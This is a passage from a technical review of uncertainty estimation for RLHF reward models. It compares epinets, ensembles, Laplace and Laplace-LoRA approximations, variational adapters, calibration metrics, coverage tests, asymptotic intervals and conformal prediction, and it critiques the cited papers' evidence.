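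The original comparison included neither epinets nor Laplace approximations. Osband and colleagues tested an epinet with an index of eight numbers on the same benchmark. It matched the other methods on marginal loss and had much lower joint loss than an ordinary ensemble of 100 networks, even though the whole model was less than twice the size of one of those networks. It also compared well with ensembles that had prior functions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, adding an epinet to a pretrained image classifier gave much lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 classifiers. Those classifiers had no prior functions, so the ImageNet result does not show how much of the gain came from the epinet's architecture. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) tested the same ImageNet epinet on images that differed from the training images and found that its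 large advantage in joint prediction persisted.

*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) tests Laplace approximations, which put a Gaussian around the fitted weights, on seven of the Testbed's problems. On a scale where uniform guessing scores 1 and lower is better, a single network scored 0.39 and an ensemble 0.38, which agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary ensembles add little. The two Laplace versions did worse, scoring 0.57 and 0.64, although they were about as accurate. Kristiadi and colleagues had expected Laplace to do at least as well as a single network, and they call the results preliminary. They converted the Gaussian into class probabilities with a formula that normally handles each input separately, which would discard the correlations that a joint test rewards, but they report that other conversions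 gave comparable results. In the same paper, Laplace approximations beat an ensemble of five on a marginal measure for small regression datasets.

An outside group has reproduced part of the ranking on a small scale, for single networks and ordinary ensembles. The evidence that epinets beat large ensembles comes mostly from the DeepMind researchers who invented them. Kirsch and colleagues agreed that joint predictions matter. But after their first experiments, which used dropout on handwritten digits, they doubted that current methods can produce good joint predictions for networks with many parameters.

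### Tests on language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) added an epinet to BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters, and used it to choose which examples to label. At each step they drew 40 unlabeled candidates and trained on the four whose predicted probabilities varied most with z. In the Welsh example, this rule gives the coin-flip comparison a priority of zero and the one-fact comparison a high priority. Ranking by entropy, a common alternative, favors predictions close to 50%. It gives both comparisons the same priority and so uses labels on questions where raters are simply divided.

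Across the classification tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the epinet matched ordinary fine-tuning with half as many labels on average. The ordinary method had an advantage, because the researchers tuned it separately for each amount of data and picked its best stopping point in hindsight. On MNLI, one of the larger tasks, choosing examples by entropy never reached the ordinary method's final performance. The epinet did much worse with randomly chosen examples, so the benefit came largely from the choice of data. Ensembles and dropout also saved labels but required more computation. Gleave and Irving had concluded earlier that year that ensembles were not effective for this purpose in language models. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) also combines BERT with an epinet to select data.

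There is less evidence from larger models. In *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks*, Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023) attached an epinet of at most 40 million parameters to a frozen Llama-2 model with 7 billion, and trained it to predict the next token. Memory limits restricted them to 67,000 training tokens. Training converged on both real text and randomly generated tokens, so convergence shows only that the epinet can fit its training data. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) used dropout and Laplace approximations, and found that Thompson sampling clearly outperformed a policy that ignored uncertainty. This result supports using epistemic uncertainty, but not epinets in particular.

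Asghari and colleagues built their reward model on Gemma, Google's family of open models. It is an epistemic neural network in which z picks one of 100 heads, so it is closer to an ensemble with prior functions than to the epinet of 2021. Its success in collecting feedback efficiently cannot show which of the two designs is better.

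## Laplace approximations and Bayesian last layers

Ensembles and epistemic neural networks add functions to a reward model and measure how much those functions disagree, whereas a Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. The approximation's error bar depends on how quickly the fit to the comparisons worsens as the weights move away from their fitted values. The more slowly the fit worsens, the wider the range of weights that remain plausible.

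### The Gaussian around the fitted weights

Take a linear reward head with weights θ on a frozen backbone. Let z_i = φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻) be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison i, and put the prior N(0, I/α) on the weights. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior density is

ℓ(θ) = Σ log σ(θ·z_i) − (α/2)|θ|².

Training with the matching amount of weight decay finds the maximum, θ̂. The slope there is zero, so the second-order Taylor expansion has no linear term:

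ℓ(θ) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂), where H = Σ w_i z_i z_iᵀ + αI.

The number w_i = σ'(θ̂·z_i) equals p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the fitted probability of the recorded vote. Exponentiating the quadratic gives a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹, so the reward difference for any feature difference z has standard deviation

u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

A comparison adds most to H when its fitted probability is 0.5, which makes w 0.25. At a fitted probability of 0.95, w is only 0.0475. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare this lopsided case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They also note that with enough data, H⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the fitted weights across repeated datasets. If the features are correct and fixed, and the difference z is chosen in advance, θ̂·z ± 1.96u(z) then contains the true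 value about 95% of the time.

Of the practical substitutes, this width is the closest to the confidence ellipsoid of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. Both assume that the features are fixed and that the true reward is linear in them. If every w_i equals the same w, and α = wMη, then H is wM times the ellipsoid's matrix W, so the two widths are proportional. The multipliers are very different, because a proof has to allow for the least informative votes possible and for an optimizer that searches in every direction. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) derives a bound from the same kind of matrix without the w_i. With two features, 100 comparisons, a regularizer of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, its multiplier is about 100.

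### A case with two features

Suppose the responses in 100 comparisons differ by one unit of the first feature and not at all in the second, so that z = (1,0) each time. The votes split evenly, which makes w = 1/4. With α = 1,

H = diag(100 × 1/4 + 1, 1) = diag(26, 1).

The width for a unit of the first feature is 1/√26 ≈ 0.20. For a unit of the second feature, it is still 1, as it was before anyone voted. In the next table, we change one thing at a time.

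| Setting | Width, first feature | Width, second feature |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1/4, α = 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| w omitted, α = 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Fitted probability 0.95, α = 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| w = 1/4, α = 0.01 | 0.20 | 10 |
| w = 1/4, α = 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Some active-learning methods omit w to save computation. The practical algorithm in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), for example, replaces the inverse Hessian with the inverse covariance of the feature differences. If every w were 1/4, this would roughly halve the widths in well-measured directions, and a developer could compensate with a larger c. But where the fitted probability is 0.95, omitting w gives a width of 0.10 instead of 0.42. The error therefore varies between directions, so no single c can correct it.

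Shen and colleagues tested the versions with and without w for choosing which pairs to label, using responses from three language models and an existing reward model as the rater. They picked each batch to maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the posterior. The version with w produced better and more stable reward models. Some of that gain may come from avoiding pairs with an obvious winner, since w also changes how much a candidate pair counts.

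The Laplace width includes the sampling error that an ensemble can miss when its members differ only in their seeds. In the earlier example of a 75 to 25 split, w is 0.1875 and the width without a prior is 1/√18.75 = 0.23, which is the correct standard error. For the three unanimous votes that gave a bootstrap ensemble no spread, the Laplace width is 0.79, close to the width of the exact posterior.

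### Flaws that the features do not encode

A last-layer Gaussian, like separate heads on a shared backbone, misses uncertainty about differences that the backbone's features don't capture. If a correct proof and a subtly flawed one have the same feature vector, their feature difference z is zero, so u(z) = 0 and c·u(z) is zero however large c is. More comparisons between such proofs don't help either, as long as the backbone stays frozen.

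A flaw usually moves the features a little. But H is never smaller than αI, so the width can't exceed |z|/√α. If the flaw moves the feature vector by 0.05 and α = 1, the width is at most 0.05, even if raters would mark the flawed proof down by three points. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features, and suspect it worked because the embeddings they used were already close to linear in the reward.

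Most developers also train the backbone on the comparisons. The last-layer formula then treats the learned features as known in advance and leaves out the possibility that another training run would have produced different ones.

A linear head can be too confident even when the features contain the relevant information. The predicted reward θ̂·z and the width u(z) both grow in proportion to z, so if the head has learned to reward length, the width grows no faster than the predicted advantage of a longer answer, as it did for the ensemble whose members all rewarded length. The normalization before the last layer of most language models limits how far features can move in a given direction, but it doesn't change the ratio of reward to width along that direction.

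### Curvature at a single point

For a linear head, ℓ has a single peak, but the posterior around it may be lopsided. With the three unanimous votes from before and a prior weakened from α = 1 to α = 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10), the fitted difference is 4.2 and the Laplace width is 4.4, which gives a 95% interval from about −4.4 to 12.8. The exact posterior's interval runs from about 0.9 to 23. After three straight wins, the first response is very unlikely to be worse but could be far better, and a symmetric Gaussian can't express this. Both ends of the Laplace interval are too low, so pessimistic and optimistic rules would both undervalue the winner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, raises a similar concern about methods that choose comparisons by optimal design, which often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

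The table shows how much the width depends on the prior precision α. In a direction that no comparison has tested, the width is 1/√α, regardless of the rest of the data. The value of α is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the features. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all rewards unchanged but doubles the width in the untested direction if α stays the same.

Developers can take α from the weight decay used in training, tune it on held-out comparisons, or choose the value that maximizes the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training votes averaged over the prior. Held-out comparisons usually resemble the training data, so they contain little information about the right width for the unusual responses an optimized policy writes.

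When a Laplace approximation covers more than the last layer, the posterior it approximates may have several peaks. For example, if longer answers in the training data were also more accurate, one training run might produce a reward model that measures length, and another might produce one that measures accuracy. A Laplace approximation describes only the region around the solution found by a single run. Ensemble members can find different solutions, although members that start from the same pretrained model may not.

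### Laplace-LoRA

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from the last layer to low-rank adapters throughout the network. Its method, Laplace-LoRA, trains the adapters as usual, then puts a Gaussian around the fitted weights. With rank-8 adapters, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has about 6 million of these weights, so H would have about 36 trillion entries.

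To make this manageable, Laplace-LoRA ignores interactions between layers and splits each layer's part of H into two factors. Let a be the layer's input vector and g the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight from input j to output k is a_j·g_k. The exact curvature requires averaging products such as a_j a_m g_k g_n over the data. Kronecker-factored curvature instead multiplies the average of a_j a_m by the average of g_k g_n, which is correct if the two products are uncorrelated.

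For an adapter matrix of 8 by 4,096, the factors replace about a billion entries with one 8 by 8 matrix and one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The larger one is still as big as the weight matrix that the adapter was meant to avoid training, so Laplace-LoRA keeps only a low-rank version of it. A cheaper approximation that ignores all correlations between weights did not improve calibration consistently. (The printed formula for the covariance has the wrong sign on the prior term. Taken literally, it would make a stronger prior widen the error bars.)

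Laplace-LoRA predicts with a linear approximation of the network around the fitted weights, which usually works better than sampling weights and running the full network. For a reward model, the resulting width is √(qᵀH⁻¹q), where q is the difference between the two rewards' gradients with respect to the adapter weights. These gradients replace the features φ. Two proofs with identical final features can still have different gradients in earlier layers, so the width between them can be nonzero.

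Yang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions. The table shows its calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, where lower is better) on two sizes of Winogrande, a test of common sense.

| Method | Small set, α from training data | Small set, α from validation data | Medium set, α from training data | Medium set, α from validation data |
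|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2% | 30.8% | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 24.7% | – | 17.9% | – |
| Temperature scaling | – | 12.8% | – | 6.3% |
| Laplace, last layer only | 22.8% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 3.8% |
| Laplace, all adapters | 2.1% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 4.8% |

The headings about α apply only to the two Laplace rows. When α was chosen by marginal likelihood, applying the Laplace approximation to all the adapters worked far better than applying it to the last layer alone. When α was chosen with a validation set, the gap shrank on the small dataset and reversed on the medium one. This suggests that the choice of α matters a great deal, but the validation experiments also used less training data and stopped training at different points.

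Temperature scaling divides the model's outputs by a single number learned from validation data. It gives no interval around its predictions, yet its calibration error came fairly close to that of Laplace-LoRA. A low calibration error therefore doesn't establish that a method can distinguish uncertainty due to missing data from uncertainty due to disagreement among raters. Laplace-LoRA's improvement also held up only partly on unfamiliar questions. After training on elementary science, it cut the calibration error on law questions from 35.2% to 24.7%, which is still very poor.

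Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model for best-of-n sampling. They computed a width for each response separately, so the widths include any uncertainty about the free constant. Other work estimates uncertainty from the final features alone. *RewardUQ* includes a Bayesian linear head, and AdvPO (2024) uses last-layer widths to restrain a policy during reinforcement learning.

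### Choosing comparisons with a last-layer posterior

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used a last-layer Laplace approximation to decide which responses to compare. They built a reward model from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and computed the exact Hessian for a head of about 512 weights. But training also updated the roughly 6 million parameters in the last two layers, so the Gaussian approximation covered fewer than one in 10,000 of the trained weights.

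The policy writes several candidate responses for each prompt. The algorithm picks the first response by Thompson sampling, using one draw of the head's weights. It then picks a second by combining two scores, one that favors candidates likely to win and one that favors candidates whose chance of beating the first response is most uncertain. A baseline compared two randomly chosen responses from the policy. PairRM, an existing reward model, stood in for the human raters.

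After 1,400 comparisons, an equal mix of the two scores gave a reward model with 59.7% accuracy on unseen prompts, against 56.1% for the baseline, averaged over three runs. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5% and the baseline 54.9%. These gains are 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points; the paper's figures of 6% and 14% are relative.

It is hard to attribute these gains to the error bars. In the longer run, the best setting gave no weight to the uncertainty score, and choosing rivals by uncertainty alone gave only 58.7%. Cercola and colleagues explain that exploration helps less once the reward model has more data. But the baseline's accuracy was lower with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests that single runs vary considerably. They also did not test the same selection rule with an ensemble or without a posterior, or check whether the intervals contained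 the true reward.

Their other experiment is clearer evidence that the method needs little computation. It involved minimizing the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a narrow curved valley, using queries that reveal only which of two points is better. The experiment compared the last-layer method with preferential Bayesian optimization, which models the function with a Gaussian process and requires computation that grows as the cube of the number of queries. In two dimensions, the last-layer method finished with 44% lower error on average. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the last-layer method completed all 4,000. The size of the last-layer method's Hessian depends only on the number of features.

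### Laplace against ensembles and variational methods

Variational methods also fit a Gaussian to the weights, but they learn its variances during training by measuring the loss with noise added to the weights. The Gaussian's width therefore reflects a region around the fitted weights instead of the curvature at one point. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared two of these methods, BLoB and ScalaBL, with Laplace-LoRA, ensembles of ten adapters, dropout and temperature scaling. They also included TFB, which adds noise to a finished adapter and increases the noise scale until accuracy on a reference dataset starts to fall. The base models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

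Laplace-LoRA's results were inconsistent across datasets. BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB were the most promising methods overall, and often outperformed ensembles with less training. (ScalaBL comes from the same research group as this comparison.) Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, so tuning α for each dataset might have helped Laplace-LoRA.

It used the most memory of all the methods, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. Yang and colleagues reported only 1 to 5% extra memory, but they measured training and calculating the curvature, whereas Samplawski and colleagues measured prediction. The difference presumably arises because linearized prediction needs a gradient over all the adapter weights for every new input. That would be a serious drawback in best-of-n sampling or PPO, where the reward model scores many responses.

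Laplace also did badly when uncertainty guided the choice of which examples to label. In a task that matched plots to equations, each method started with ten labeled examples and repeatedly picked ten more. Every other Bayesian method had a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature. Laplace did better when they added heavy noise to medical images, where it and the variational methods were much less confident in their wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning was.

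With more training data, all the methods performed nearly the same on test questions like those in training. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which introduces another variational adapter, found its largest calibration gains when the test data differed from the training data. When the two differed only slightly, adjusting an ordinary model after training still worked well. Neither that paper nor Samplawski and colleagues tested reward models.

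Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used pairwise comparisons, though in control tasks and with networks of only two hidden layers of 64 units. They compared Laplace, an ensemble of five, dropout and last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo with their own method, an extended Kalman filter. The filter keeps a Gaussian over 200 combinations of the network's weights and updates it after every comparison. For a linear head with the right noise variance, each update would add one term w·zzᵀ to H, as in a Laplace approximation.

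Across 12 tasks with 60 comparisons each, the filter predicted held-out votes at least as well as the other methods and ran about five times faster than the ensemble. A Gaussian posterior can therefore compete with an ensemble on small networks. Zhou and Biyik designed the method for a single annotator and caution that its posterior has a single peak. With labels from a crowd, none of the five methods predicted the votes well. The single peak can't fully explain this, because the ensemble's members can converge to different solutions and the ensemble also predicted poorly.

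## Testing whether the intervals cover the true reward

True rewards can't be observed directly, and raters supply only choices, which are partly random. Suppose a reward model estimates that the first response's reward is 1.1 higher than the second's, with an error bar from 0.5 to 1.7. A single vote for either response would neither confirm nor refute that estimate, since at a difference of 1.1 about a quarter of votes should still go to the second response.

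Collecting many votes on the same pair would show whether the interval covers the true reward. With 400 votes on an evenly divided pair, the estimated log odds are accurate to within about ±0.2. But checking a thousand pairs this way would take 400,000 votes, more than the 273,000 comparisons in the largest *RewardUQ* training set. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on indirect measures, which pool single votes on many different pairs.

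### Calibration of predictions and of bounds

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort comparisons into bins by predicted probability, then compare each bin's average prediction p_b with the frequency f_b of the predicted choice:

expected calibration error = Σ_b (N_b/N) · |f_b − p_b|,

where N_b is the number of comparisons in bin b and N is the total. If the predictions in a bin average 0.80 and raters made the predicted choice 74% of the time, the bin contributes 0.06 times its share of the comparisons.

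This tests the predicted probabilities and ignores the error bars. *RewardUQ* introduces a companion measure for the error bars, the expected bound calibration error. A pair of reward intervals gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that one response beats the other. The measure sorts comparisons by their lower bounds and charges only for bounds that are too high:

expected bound calibration error = Σ_b (N_b/N) · max(l_b − f_b, 0),

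where l_b is the average lower bound in the bin. Upper bounds need no separate calculation. Every comparison enters the evaluation twice, once in each order, and an upper bound on the chance that y beats y' is one minus a lower bound on the chance that y' beats y.

Because the penalty is one-sided, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 score perfectly. Binning can also hide wrong bounds, because f_b averages over comparisons with different true probabilities. For example, if every lower bound in a bin is 0.6, and the true probability is 0.9 for half the comparisons and 0.4 for the rest, f_b will be about 0.65. The bin then incurs no penalty, even though half its bounds are wrong.

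Even an error bar of zero width can score perfectly if the predictions are calibrated. In the earlier example of questions about Welsh inheritance law, suppose the true probability is 0.95 for half of the comparisons and 0.05 for the rest, and the reward model always predicts 0.5.

| Bounds on every legal comparison | Bound calibration error | Intervals containing the true probability |
|---|---|---|
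| 0 and 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

The ordinary calibration error is also zero in all three rows. The bound calibration error can therefore be low at any level of coverage. A high value is more informative, because if the average lower bound in a bin exceeds the observed frequency by more than chance allows, some of those bounds must be wrong.

*RewardUQ* adds a second group of measures, which penalize needless width. A prediction is confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap, and true if the response that the rater picked has the higher estimated reward. Let A be the accuracy, CT the share of comparisons where the prediction is confident and true, and CF the share where it is confident and false. The ranking score is

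CT/(A + t(1 − A)) − CF/((1 − A) + tA), with t = 0.2.

A reward model with 80% accuracy scores 0.95 if it is confident exactly when it is right. It scores 0 if its error bars are infinitely wide, because no prediction is confident, and 0.40 if it has no error bars, because every prediction is confident.

These rates give enormous intervals no advantage, but they do not measure coverage. An interval from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as confident and true even if the actual difference is 3. If three raters in four prefer the first response, even a narrow interval around the correct difference will count as confident and false for the quarter of votes that favor the second. For the legal questions, the ranking score is zero in all three rows of the table.

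### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* applies these measures to its head ensemble, its LoRA ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head whose Laplace approximation omits the weights w. Some of the backbones come from Qwen3, a general-purpose family of open models, and have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The rest come from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

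They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, setting the coefficients c by hand. They discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound calibration error above 0.01. Of the remaining settings, they kept the one with the highest ranking score. To see whether the results depended on the data, they also trained every method on a Skywork dataset of 77,000 comparisons and on the 273,000 comparisons behind the Tulu 3 language model. The final test was RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

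The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The head ensemble and the linear head, which both keep the backbone frozen, did much better when they started from Skywork than from plain Qwen3. On Qwen3 they fell behind the adapters and dropout, whose training can change the features. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which started from general-purpose models, could have gained from a backbone already tuned for reward modeling.

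That advice improves the reward model but may not improve coverage. With a Skywork backbone, the head's error bar doesn't account for any mistakes the backbone learned from the earlier 26 million pairs. We can't detect this problem from the ranking score, because higher accuracy raises the score whether or not the interval widths match the errors.

On RewardBench, the calibration error typically stayed below 0.10 and the bound calibration error below 0.04, both looser limits than those used for tuning. The one clear failure was the head ensemble with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, whose bound calibration error rose sharply and whose ranking score worsened. The researchers suspect overfitting. Larger models also brought diminishing returns more generally, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

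The researchers chose not to train any policies because noise from reinforcement learning could have obscured differences between the error bars. Their results therefore apply to benchmark responses and do not show how the same error bars behave on responses selected by an optimizer.

### Disagreement and actual error

*RewardUQ* had only human choices to check against. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had come closer to the truth four years earlier by replacing the raters with a model. They worked with the comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and with language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Every ensemble member started from the same pretrained model with a new final layer, and then trained all of its weights on a random half of the comparisons, with double weight on each. (Ahmed and colleagues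 later described these members as sharing a backbone, but they shared only their starting weights.)

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated against human choices. To test whether disagreement among its members was also informative, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full human dataset and sampled new labels from the oracle's probabilities. They then trained ensembles on part of this artificial data. Because they knew the probability behind every label, they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

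They then computed the rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' predicted probabilities. The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Squaring the higher figure, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error by their estimate. Training each member on a different random half helped slightly, but not significantly. In a separate experiment with human labels, they used the ensemble to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label, and the resulting reward model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

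The low correlation is weaker evidence against ensembles than it looks, because an error bar describes the typical size of an error, while the actual error also depends on chance. Even if every error were Gaussian with exactly the standard deviation its error bar gives, the rank correlation between width and error would be only about 0.4 when about two thirds of the standard deviations lie within a factor of 1.65 of the median. A high correlation would not establish coverage either, because dividing every width by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged. The failure to reduce the number of labels needed is stronger evidence against ensembles, although Gleave and Irving note that they tested only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat.

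They blamed the shared pretrained model and suggested pretraining several language models separately or building uncertainty into pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues tried separate pretraining a year later, but their reward models still shared some mistakes. According to *RewardUQ*, researchers typically adopted one method instead and judged it by the policy it produced or the labels it saved, without examining the error bars themselves.

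### Counting with a gold model

A gold reward model makes a direct test possible, because it assigns a known reward to every response:

1. Generate pairs of responses, compute the gold reward difference for each pair, and draw a vote at random with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for that difference.
2. Train a reward model and its error bar on these votes, with the coefficient c fixed in advance.
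3. On new pairs, count how often the gold difference lies within c·u of the predicted difference.
4. Repeat the count for best-of-n winners and for responses from optimized policies, comparing each with a response from the reference model.

The random draw in the first step is essential. Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, because they had found that random labels gave noisier results. Gold differences of 0.1 and 3 then produce the same label, so the labels contain no direct information about the size of a difference. If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all its rewards always increases the likelihood of the labels. Gao and colleagues corrected the scale afterwards using gold probabilities on a validation set, and shifted each model's rewards so that the initial policy's average reward was zero. A coverage test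 on such a model would have to rescale the interval widths by the same factor, so it would partly test the correction.

One training run is not enough to estimate coverage precisely, even with thousands of test pairs. If a reward model happens to overrate long answers, its intervals may miss on every pair with a long answer. A 95% confidence set contains the true reward function in 95% of repeated datasets, so the experimenter has to draw new votes and retrain several times. Retraining takes little compute for heads on a frozen backbone, because the features stay the same, but a lot for ensembles of full models.

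No one appears to have published results from this test with language models. Gleave and Irving knew the true probabilities but reported a correlation rather than coverage. Gao and colleagues, and later Coste and colleagues, had gold rewards but used them to track policy quality. Published coverage counts for rewards learned from comparisons come from a much smaller setting.

### Asymptotic intervals

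Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals from the classical theory of large samples. They allow raters to differ in reliability, so that the probability of picking y over y' is

σ(s(v) · (r(x,y) − r(x,y'))),

where s(v) depends on a rater's characteristics v, such as age or familiarity with language models. A value of 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, 0 means that the rater chooses at random, and a negative value means that the rater tends to pick the worse response. Both the reward and s are linear in known features. One coefficient in s stays fixed, since otherwise doubling s and halving every reward would change nothing.

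Fitting both at once is harder than fitting an ordinary linear head, because the log-likelihood may no longer have a single peak. Liu and colleagues alternate small steps on the reward weights and the reliability weights. They prove that if training starts close enough to the truth, the error in the fitted reward approaches a Gaussian distribution as the number of comparisons M and the number of training steps grow. The 95% interval for a response with features φ is

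θ̂·φ ± 1.96u, where u = √(φᵀVφ/M) and V = (H₁₁ − H₁₂H₂₂⁻¹H₂₁)⁻¹.

Here H₁₁ is the average curvature of the loss in the reward weights, H₂₂ is the average curvature in the reliability weights, and H₁₂ and H₂₁ contain the cross terms. With H₁₁ alone, u would be a Laplace width without a prior. The subtracted term widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about the raters' reliability.

In a simulation with three reward features and two unknown reliability weights, Liu and colleagues counted how often the 95% intervals for four responses contained the true reward.

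| Setting | Comparisons per unknown weight | Coverage across the four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 200 comparisons | 40 | 91.7–94.3% |
| Simulation, 400 comparisons | 80 | 92.2–92.3% |
| Simulation, 600 comparisons | 120 | 94.9–95.3% |
| Language model, about 34,000 training comparisons | 16 | Unknown |

The intervals covered the true reward at close to the intended rate, falling slightly short in the smaller samples, in a simulation where every assumption held by construction. The last row shows the intervals applied to PRISM, a dataset of choices by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The reward there is modeled as linear in 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B, an older open language model. The theory lets M grow while the number of features stays fixed, so PRISM's 16 comparisons per weight don't closely match the conditions in the theory or the simulation. The intervals also depend on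 the true reward being linear in OPT's features, which no amount of data can ensure.

Liu and colleagues also give intervals for the difference between two responses. They treat the two reward estimates as independent and add their variances when the responses come from different language models. But both estimates use the same fitted weights, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.4 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.18, whereas adding the variances gives 0.57.

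This may explain an odd result in their comparison of two chatbots, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. They recorded a tie whenever the interval for the difference between the two answers contained zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, counting ties as half a win, so it had only six more wins than losses. In one tie, the estimated difference was 0.02 and the interval ran from −1.14 to 1.18. Overly wide intervals are safe for a pessimistic rule, but they hide real differences.

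In the best-of-n experiments, the response with the highest lower limit was selected and then scored by a gold model, Eurus-RM-7B. Using the lower limit raised the average gold score in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered five values of n and four versions of the selection rule. The gains were small, and no standard errors were reported. Under the basic rule, the gold score fell by about 50 points between n = 40 and n = 128, whether or not the lower limit was used. The gold model did not generate the training labels, so its scores cannot show whether the intervals had the right coverage.

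Some intervals with a similar formula measure a different kind of randomness. *IRPM* (2026), which trains reward models that write out their judgments, samples G scores for each side of a comparison and forms a t-interval from their mean and standard deviation. This interval measures noise in the model's own scoring, so it shrinks as G grows, even without new human data. *IRPM* presents it as a practical heuristic without a strict coverage guarantee.

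### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the errors. The developer holds out examples with known outcomes, measures how far the model's predictions miss on them, and widens new intervals accordingly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply the idea to reward models that learn from numerical ratings. Their method, UARM, works in four steps:

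1. Train the model to predict quantiles of the rating that a response will receive. The quantiles divide the range of plausible ratings into slices with equal estimated probability, and a slice is narrow where the model expects many ratings.
2. For each held-out response, find the narrowest block of one slice, then of two adjacent slices, and so on, until the block contains the actual rating. Record the number of slices.
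3. Sort these numbers. For 90% coverage with 999 held-out responses, take the 900th smallest.
4. For a new response, use the narrowest block with that many slices as the interval.

Training uses the pinball loss. For the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 times the gap between the rating and the estimate when the rating is above the estimate, and 0.1 times the gap when it is below, so the total loss is smallest when nine in ten ratings fall below the estimate.

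The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new response is exchangeable with the 999 held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally probable, then its number of slices is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it is among the lowest 900 is at least 90%. This holds even if the predicted quantiles are inaccurate, though poor ones make the intervals wide.

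The proof also works only if each block lies inside the next larger one, a condition that Pan and colleagues omit from their theorem. If ratings cluster around 1 and 5, the narrowest block of three slices may contain 1 while the narrowest block of four contains only ratings near 5. If the chosen size is four, a rating of 1 then falls outside the final interval, even though three slices were enough to cover it. Taking the union of all the blocks up to the chosen size would restore the guarantee.

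The 90% coverage is an average over responses, so if one prompt in ten concerns law, the intervals could miss on every legal prompt and still satisfy the guarantee. A second theorem gives 90% coverage for nearly every individual response as the calibration set grows. It assumes that the distribution of each response's ratings has a single peak and that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones, but intervals built from the true quantiles would be valid without calibration.

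Another problem is that the intervals cover the next observed rating, which includes the aleatoric randomness of raters, while pessimism needs an interval for the average rating. If half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, a 90% interval has to reach from 1 to 5 even after a million ratings, when the average is known almost exactly. A wide interval may therefore mean either missing data or disagreement among raters, so penalizing its width would push a policy away from controversial answers as well as unfamiliar ones.

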